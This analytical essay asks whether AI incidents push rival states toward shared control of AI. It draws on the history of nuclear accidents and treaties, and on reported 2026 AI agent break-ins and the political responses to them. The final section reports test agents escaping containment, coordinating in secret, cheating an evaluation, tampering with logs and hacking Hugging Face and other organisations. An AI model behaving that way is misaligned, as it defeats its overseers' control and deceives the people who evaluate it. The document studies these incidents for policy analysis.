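Such an attack is likely. Hackers have interrupted power and fuel supplies without AI, and in 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign that its Claude system had mostly carried out. In 2025 and 2026, intruders used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. An attack could come while states still had time to share control of frontier AI, since it would not require a system that people could no longer control. But defenders might prevent it if developers let them use powerful new models first.

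The essay compares two cases to explain what makes an attack visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline and paid $4.4 million. The attack did no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls, but Americans queued to panic-buy petrol, prices rose, and the White House became involved. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The essay concludes that what people notice is disruption to everyday life.

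Two cases cannot settle this, because they differ in other ways. The fuel shortage lasted days rather than hours, and it happened in the United States. Americans might have remembered a blackout in Ohio quite well. Location could matter a great deal for pooling, because pooling requires both Washington and Beijing to take an event seriously even if only one of them has suffered from it.

It would be harder for an attack to be sudden and unexpected. If cyberattacks gradually become more frequent and more harmful, a single attack may not stand out. People have also been predicting attacks on infrastructure for years, so a new one would surprise them only if it did exceptional damage or if the AI was far more capable than they had thought. The condition that an event be unexpected conflicts with the condition that it be likely, because the disasters experts can predict most confidently are the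 least able to change anyone's mind.

Investigators would probably find it easier to prove AI's role in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers changed their code revealed that they were using AI, and a model's developer can sometimes find evidence in its own records. The public might still disagree about what happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now live in such different information environments that societies may no longer hear warnings as they once did.

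A backlash against further AI development is the least likely part. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Many governments would probably draw the same conclusion and buy more AI. If a hostile state had carried out the attack, people would be angry at that state. Governments could pool AI without a backlash against it, but anger at a rival would turn them against the states they would have to share it with.

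The essay's case studies don't assess whether a response was available, because that depends on what advocates have prepared and hardly at all on the event. The response to the Colonial attack was sensible but narrow. Within three weeks, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to the government, but the order covered no other industry.

### When discounting is right, and when it does not happen

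People who assume that an accident does not foretell a catastrophe are usually right. Suppose an official thinks that either one in ten AI incidents of a certain kind would become a disaster or only one in a thousand would, and considers the two rates equally likely. After 20 such incidents without a disaster, the official should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 11 per cent. It is rational to feel reassured by this, but a safety engineer who already knew that the true rate was one in ten would also be rational to see the same incidents as 20 narrow escapes.

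The official's calculation works only if the next incident is like the previous 20. If the earlier ones involved models that could not have resisted shutdown, they provide hardly any evidence about models that could. Discounting an incident is therefore most reasonable when the technology is stable, and frontier AI is still changing.

Some modest events have also provoked large reactions. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 frightened the American public although it caused no immediate deaths. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about six metres, seriously injuring her. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said it had withheld information about the accident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road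 nationwide, and General Motors, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. But Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in San Francisco, so regulators evidently blamed Cruise rather than driverless cars in general.

Polls on self-driving cars also suggest that incidents affect opinion. The American Automobile Association found that the share of US drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle fell from 78 per cent at the start of 2017 to 63 per cent late that year. It had risen to 73 per cent by April 2018, after Herzberg's death and a fatal crash involving a Tesla, and was still 71 per cent early in 2019. Fear had been falling before the crashes, however, so they may only have interrupted that decline.

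One set of experiments suggests that people do not treat each AI failure as an isolated fault. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) told participants about mistakes, such as the wrongful refusal of disability benefits, made by government officials or by algorithms doing the same work. Participants generalized more readily from one algorithm's mistake to another algorithm than from one official's mistake to another official. They seemed to see algorithms as much alike. Engineers and regulators may look for the particular fault while the public draws a conclusion about AI in general.

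These studies measured fear and expectations of failure, but people who hold them may not support a treaty, let alone giving a common body control over a national AI industry. The studies also don't show whether accidents shift opinion more than anything else does. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. No AI disaster occurred in those months, but millions of people tried ChatGPT. If concern can rise that far without an accident, public indifference may not be the main obstacle to government action.

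## What nuclear power accidents added to international control, step by step

Governments that do little after one accident may still act after several, if each accident leads to a rule or an organisation that they can build on after the next. Rival states have run reactors since the 1950s, so nuclear power offers a long record of this. This section examines five of the best-known accidents in turn. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, already existed when the first of them occurred. Between 1957 and 2015, these accidents led governments to accept duties to report radioactive releases that cross borders and to let other governments review their safety measures, but none led them to give an international body the power to decide whether a reactor may run.

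The times in brackets run from the accident to the change.

| Accident | Harm | Main change at home | Main international change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, October 1957 | Reactor fire; perhaps 240 cancers, by later estimates | Licensing law for commercial reactors (about 2 years) | None |
| Browns Ferry, United States, March 1975 | Cable fire; no deaths and no release of radiation | Fire protection rule (5 years 8 months) | None |
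| Three Mile Island, United States, March 1979 | Partial meltdown; no immediate deaths; about 140,000 people left the area | Plant operators' own inspection body (9 months); reform of the regulator | Safety reviews by invitation (3 years) |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, April 1986 | About 30 deaths within months and a UN estimate of up to 4,000 eventually; about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Safety changes to reactors of the same type (from 1986) | Two conventions (5 months); world association of operators (3 years); Convention on Nuclear Safety (8 years) |
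| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | No deaths from acute radiation; more than 160,000 people displaced | Independent regulator (18 months) | Voluntary action plan (6 months); Vienna Declaration (almost 4 years) |

The size of the harm explains little of this pattern. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but transformed American regulation. Fukushima displaced more people than the first Chernobyl evacuation, yet the worldwide agreements that followed it were not binding.

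### Windscale and Browns Ferry

The reactor that caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs, so this was not strictly a power accident. The authorities destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, and part of the radioactive cloud drifted over continental Europe. The IAEA was already more than two months old, but no international agreement followed. One likely reason is that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States, withheld the full inquiry report. Britain released it only 30 years later. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959 that exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

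At Browns Ferry, in Alabama, a worker was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the foam around electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems for one reactor. Operators improvised another way to cool it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, issued guidance and then, in November 1980, a binding rule on fire protection. These measures were a sensible repair of one fault, like NASA's new booster joint after Challenger, and the NRC had not finished them when the accident at Three Mile Island happened.

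### From an American institute to a world association

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began like an earlier incident that nobody had warned its operators about. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and about half the core melted.

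The owners of American nuclear plants responded in December 1979 by founding and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, INPO set standards, inspected its members' plants and showed them how they compared with one another, so a badly run company had to answer to its peers as well as to the government. The companies had good reason to accept this, since an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

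Other governments took an interest in the accident but signed no agreements in response. The US State Department passed on the NRC's reports, and France and the Netherlands sent observers. Regulators abroad changed their emergency plans and operator training. The Option Space argues that no agreement followed because Three Mile Island exposed faults in American regulation that the United States could correct by itself. The accident harmed no other country and revealed no gap in international law.

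It did add to what the IAEA could offer. In 1982 the agency began sending expert teams to review safety at individual plants, but only when the host government invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it published voluntary guidelines on mutual help in nuclear emergencies and on exchanging information about radioactive releases that cross borders. These measures were modest, but they meant officials had already worked through both subjects before Chernobyl.

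After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 and modelled its peer reviews on INPO's. Engineers from other companies, often in other countries, visit a plant, watch how its staff work and report their findings to its managers. After Fukushima, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews.

A method that American companies devised after an accident with no immediate deaths had spread to Soviet reactors ten years later. This counts against the dilemma's second premise, that small shocks leave nothing for later ones to build on. But it took a far worse accident to spread the method abroad, and WANO, whose members are operators, cannot close a reactor. When it inspects a plant, the owner keeps the report confidential and decides what to do about it.

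### Why Chernobyl produced two conventions in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government admitted to an accident only after Sweden pressed it, and gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting with the IAEA. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on providing assistance after them.

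The fallout contaminated land from Ukraine to Scandinavia and Germany, which gave foreign governments a grievance that no reform inside the Soviet Union could settle. Its composition and the wind direction also pointed to one reactor, and once Moscow had confirmed the accident, nobody could seriously dispute its source.

The IAEA was the other advantage. The Soviet Union already belonged to it, and both blocs trusted its experts. Its staff included lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 gave them a starting point. The Option Space argues that without the agency, governments would probably have needed years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took 20 years from proposal to adoption, and the Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, though the newsletter concedes that both were much more complicated. The Mine Ban Treaty, which diplomats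 negotiated in 14 months outside the usual UN forum, may be a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the agency saved months rather than decades.

Soviet politics also helped, because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to promise greater openness. The two conventions were easy to accept, since neither restricted what a government could build or run.

### What governments agreed to do

The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. A state "may" report other accidents but does not have to. The duty to notify would not have covered Browns Ferry, and probably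 not Three Mile Island, where the release was negligible.

The government that had the accident initially decides whether the convention covers it. The IAEA passes on the information it receives, but the convention gives it no power to investigate. A state can exempt itself from arbitration and from the International Court of Justice when it joins, and it can leave with a year's notice. The convention took effect within about a month because it needed the consent of only three states, which Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave. Of the six steps from exchanging information to joint control, the convention belongs on the second, notifying accidents.

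The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), adopted at the same session, lets a state ask others for help. The states asked must answer promptly but may refuse, and the requesting state directs any work on its own territory. This hardly counts as a step, because no state gives up any control.

Rules on how to run a reactor took much longer. According to the IAEA's record of the negotiations, experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 before governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) that June, eight years after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, which gave Western governments a closer view of its ageing reactors and a new reason to worry about them, so Chernobyl was not the only cause of the convention.

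The 1994 convention requires each state to license its nuclear power plants, to inspect them and to separate the regulator's work from the promotion of nuclear energy. At least every three years, governments meet to question one another about the written reports each has submitted on its own compliance. Under the strictest provision, a state must make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to a plant that falls short, and should plan to shut it down if it cannot be brought up to standard. But the state chooses the shutdown date, and may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account. If governments disagree about what the convention means, they consult. Under the preamble, responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant.

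The convention sets common standards in the form of general principles, but its reviews are a weak substitute for inspection. Reviewers read a government's report on itself and have no right to enter its plants. Japan shows how little such reviews can achieve. It belonged to the convention from the start, yet after repeated review meetings its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan set up an independent regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

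### A weaker response to Fukushima

Fukushima received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had. All IAEA members endorsed an action plan within six months, but the plan was voluntary.

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a binding paragraph to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would require states to design and build plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. States would also have had to pursue this aim when choosing safety improvements for existing plants, which could have meant expensive changes to old reactors.

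Two-thirds of the governments voting at a review meeting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. By the time it met in Vienna in February 2015, governments knew they would not reach consensus. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is included in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). The declaration sets a similar aim for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Its principles are to guide governments "as appropriate", and governments must cover them in their national reports.

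Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had opposed the amendment, and opponents argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, The Japan Times, 2015). The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, worried that states that ratified it would end up under different rules from states that did not. Both concerns are reasonable, but they would apply to almost any attempt to strengthen a treaty.

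Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the outcome a success for nuclear safety worldwide in his agency's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal had not been achieved. The second assessment is more accurate if the goal was to create a legal duty.

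Fukushima was the second accident to receive the highest severity rating, but it added less to international control than Chernobyl, the first. Most of the fallout that came down on land fell in Japan, so no neighbour had a grievance like Sweden's after Chernobyl. The easier agreements also already existed. At the time of Chernobyl, governments did not even have a general duty to warn one another of accidents. After Fukushima, the next improvement would have extended to the design of national power plants, and two of the largest nuclear powers refused it.

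### Did authority over reactors ever move?

Each of these worldwide agreements leaves the licensing and closure of nuclear plants to national governments. The closest exceptions are in Europe, and they depended on more than accidents.

In 2014 the European Union amended its nuclear safety law to give its members a binding aim much like the Swiss one. The European Commission can take a government to court for failing to put that law into effect. However, national regulators still license the plants, and EU members had shared a court and a nuclear treaty since the 1950s. Some governments also gave up reactors under outside pressure. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the EU, and Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after Western governments promised money. These closures were in effect agreed limits, but they give little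 reason to expect the same between Washington and Beijing, because the states that accepted them wanted membership or funds from the states that asked.

IAEA inspectors do have a legal right to enter nuclear sites in most countries to check that governments are not diverting material to bombs. Governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons since 1946, and they granted this right because they feared those weapons, not because of any reactor accident.

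Successive accidents therefore strengthened international control, but only as far as common standards and reviews that a government can disregard. Five cases cannot prove that control could go no further, but they fit the expectation that states will share information about a danger long before they share decisions about it. Sharing control may be even harder for AI, since a safer reactor in one country does not put its rivals at a disadvantage.

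### Regulatory ratcheting and its costs

Rules accumulated much faster within countries than internationally, and governments seldom withdrew them. Critics of nuclear regulation complain of this "regulatory ratcheting", but anyone who hopes that moderate AI incidents will lead to control would want rules to build up this way.

The complaint is mainly about cost. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The study found that US reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, so extra years of borrowing do not explain the difference.

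Much of it came from changes to half-built plants. When the NRC issued a new requirement, a company might have to redesign a system and tear out finished pipes or cables. In the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke says that the power to demand such changes raised costs more than any other regulatory tool after the accident. He also estimates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, at a 7 per cent cost of capital. That seems too high, because it counts a full year's return on money the owner has mostly not yet spent.

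*The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports a study of seven countries and attributes the American increase in costs largely to regulation after Three Mile Island. The comparison between countries suggests that rising costs were not inevitable, but it cannot separate the accident's effect from that of everything else happening in the United States at the time.

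Nuclear plant costs had been rising for years before the Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a report which found that plants became 15 to 20 per cent more expensive between March 1967 and March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for only about 6 per cent. Some of the rest came from higher interest rates, longer schedules and safety requirements that were already getting stricter. Hultman and Koomey (2013) note that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already faced serious economic problems.

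*Uranium Triangle* (2022) also questions whether 1979 was the main turning point. It describes how the industry gradually lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had received after 1954. Public pressure contributed to this loss. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, local opponents of plants such as Diablo Canyon in California had taught themselves enough engineering and law to challenge companies and regulators.

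The accident most likely sped up a process that was already well under way. If so, the figure of 2.8 is an upper estimate of what Three Mile Island added, because plants finished after 1979 would have cost more than earlier ones anyway. This also makes nuclear power a weaker precedent for AI. A movement was already pushing for stricter rules before the accident, and a similar accident in an industry without such a movement might have led to fewer rules.

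*Uranium Triangle* finds evidence that tighter regulation made American plants safer. A fair account of the regulation's costs would weigh them against any accidents it prevented, though nobody can count those directly.

### How governments loosen the ratchet

The Nation reports that regulators enforced safety rules more strictly after Three Mile Island, until a Republican Congress turned against them in the 1990s.

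A much larger one began in May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month deadline for deciding on any new reactor. The NRC must also strictly limit when it can demand design changes during construction, the practice that Pielke blames for much of the cost.

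The order blames the NRC for ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of avoiding remote risks, and presents nuclear energy as a way to end dependence on geopolitical rivals. It names AI among the industries that need this power. A country's tightened safety rules are vulnerable to such arguments about rivalry whenever foreign competitors do not carry the same burden.

One of the changes concerns an international duty. American plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC has proposed dropping this principle while keeping the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was removing ambiguity, not lowering standards. But Article 15 of the IAEA's 1994 convention, which the United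 States has ratified, obliges governments to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC might reply that its replacement, which requires more precautions as doses approach the limit, has the same effect. A government that disagreed could ask for a consultation.

Other changes affect the people who apply the rules, and can leave a regulator unable to check whether anyone follows a rule that is still in force. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would confine the NRC's committee of outside safety experts to the reviews the law requires. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell says the agency has lost its most senior and experienced staff.

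The reversal has not undone everything that accidents added. INPO still exists, and the exposure principle is about 50 years old, so it predates Three Mile Island and was not added by that accident. The NRC also says licence applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. Still, plans for Three Mile Island itself show how far attitudes have changed. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported in 2025 that the owner planned to restart the plant's undamaged reactor, which had closed for economic reasons.

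### What a ratchet needs, and what AI may lack

People can write new rules after an accident only if they and their institutions survive it. They survived all five nuclear accidents, and even at Chernobyl the other reactors on the site were producing electricity again within two years. They have also survived every AI incident so far. They might not survive a loss of control over a much more capable system, and there is no guarantee that a long series of smaller accidents would come first.

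They also have to know what caused it. Attribution was easy at Chernobyl because fallout carries a physical record of its source and reactors don't move. For AI, The Option Space expresses doubt that investigators could readily separate a model's own behaviour from the choices of the people who deployed it, or from deliberate misuse. Whether they could may depend on who runs the model. A developer that runs it on its own computers has records, if it is willing to share them. Once anyone can download a model and run it privately, such records may not exist. Those who know the cause may also conceal it, as the British government did after Windscale, when it knew quite well what had happened and kept much of it from everyone else.

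AI most clearly lacks the time that nuclear power had between accidents. The five nuclear accidents came about 13 years apart on average. The shortest gap was the four years between Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and the NRC could not finish its fire rule in that time. International rules took even longer, and governments completed the Convention on Nuclear Safety before the next disaster only because the gap after Chernobyl was so long.

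Reactors also change slowly, so regulators were writing rules for designs that stayed much the same. Companies were still building plants they had begun in the early 1970s when regulators issued new rules after Three Mile Island, which is partly why those rules cost so much. An AI developer can replace its best model several times in the nearly six years that the fire rule took, so a rule about a particular design could be out of date before it took effect. A duty to report accidents would stay relevant longer because it does not depend on how the system works, but it would also restrict frontier development less than most other duties.

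## How governments responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission, in most cases while their developers were testing them. The disclosures came within weeks of each other, whereas nuclear regulators usually had years between accidents. Nobody died, so the incidents are a test of how governments respond to AI incidents of moderate severity. By early December, the United States and China had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. It was unclear whether they had set up a way to do so, and neither had accepted a limit on frontier development.

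### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where researchers share AI models and data. An internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

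OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate test environments, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents found a general way of cheating on the test in less than four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

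Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had the records that explained the break-in, so if it had kept quiet, governments might have seen only another anonymous cyberattack.

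OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several occasions when the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had begun in May, more than two months before the attack. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI but could not judge how it had handled those early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

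The severity of the breach depends on the measure. It killed nobody, and the known damage was unauthorised access to Hugging Face, four other online services and OpenAI's own systems. It was more serious judged by how much control OpenAI lost, because hundreds of agents worked together for days on something the company had not asked for. But OpenAI could still shut them down once it understood what was happening, so the breach was a temporary failure of containment rather than a complete loss of control.

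### Anthropic, Meta and the Australian case

Other companies then reported break-ins by their own models, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarises. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after an error in a test's setup gave the model internet access.

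In the Australian Medicare case, the victim was a government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American company's system had therefore crossed a border into another state's computers, which gave Australia a grievance a little like Sweden's after Chernobyl. But Australia is a close American ally, so the case is a much weaker test of how rivals react than a breach of a Chinese ministry would have been.

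### The responses in date order

The table sets the main responses against the six steps that lead from exchanging information to joint control.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Step towards pooling |
|---|---|---|
| August and September | OpenAI pauses some of its training | None: the company can resume alone |
| September | A senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI; ten House members ask for faster work on AI bills | None: domestic |
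| September | The US and China discuss AI during trade talks | Exchanging information |
| 23 September | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the UN Security Council | None: no state took on a duty |
| 23–24 September | Bills to ban superintelligence enter Congress | None: domestic, and not law |
| 25 September | The US and China announce further talks and an incident channel | Exchanging information, and notifying accidents in principle |
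| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | None: domestic and voluntary |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None: domestic |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping agree that humans should take part in military decisions | None: it does not restrict frontier development |

### Companies and Washington

The companies' own pauses slowed frontier development more directly than anything governments did. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that slowing down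 had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone loses ground to those that do not, which is a reason to doubt that such pauses would last.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). A bipartisan group of ten House members cited the agents' escapes in asking their leaders to speed up pending AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

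Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt work on advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules. The House version covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which includes many models already in use. During the halt, nobody could train or modify those systems, and some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison.

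Of these responses, only this bill would have made the United States stop first. It would also have the government seek international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. The bill itself is domestic regulation, though it might lead to limits agreed between countries.

Both versions were still in committee in early November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described the proposal as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November elections, but a new Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto to enact it.

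Trump preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The auditors would subject the companies to some outside scrutiny but would not give China or any other state a way to check American laboratories.

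The accord also continued an earlier policy. In June, before the Hugging Face breach, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The break-ins may have persuaded him to ask developers for more, but their participation remained voluntary.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important diplomatic response began in trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of economic talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. The dialogue was the first held in that setting, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks.

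The US and Chinese governments announced the results that week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical texts, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would qualify.

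The agreement came 66 days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. It came faster than the notification convention did after Chernobyl, mainly because it left the details for later.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a law or rule requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to operate the channel. He thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

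Triolo's threshold would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but Chan's probably would not have. A channel that opens only after serious harm would miss the early incidents that are supposed to serve as warnings of worse ones. A low threshold also has a drawback, because every report reveals something to a rival about what a country's models can do and how well its companies control them.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the US-China relationship might not support much more than the September results. In his view, the US has a lead to protect, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two governments also disagree about where any wider agreement should come from. A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) described the UN as the main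 channel for governing AI, with talks between the two countries alongside it, while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

On 23 September, during Xi's visit and on the day Sanders presented his bill, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives had urged the UN to act. The briefing did not bind any country. The Council can make binding decisions, but the United States, China and three other countries can each veto them.

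### What happened in November

Bessent expanded the agenda for the talks on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could have prepared the way for common standards, the third step, but the two sides would still have had to agree on what counts as passing a test.

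Meanwhile, the United States and China continued to compete over computing power. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. At the meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke afterwards of having safeguards on at least a "minimal" basis. Asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

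Bessent announced one specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024, so the idea did not come from the break-ins.

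In the same interview, Bessent said attackers were using dangerous Chinese models, and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against those models. A government can thus treat AI-assisted cyberattacks as a reason both to talk to a rival and to stay ahead of it.

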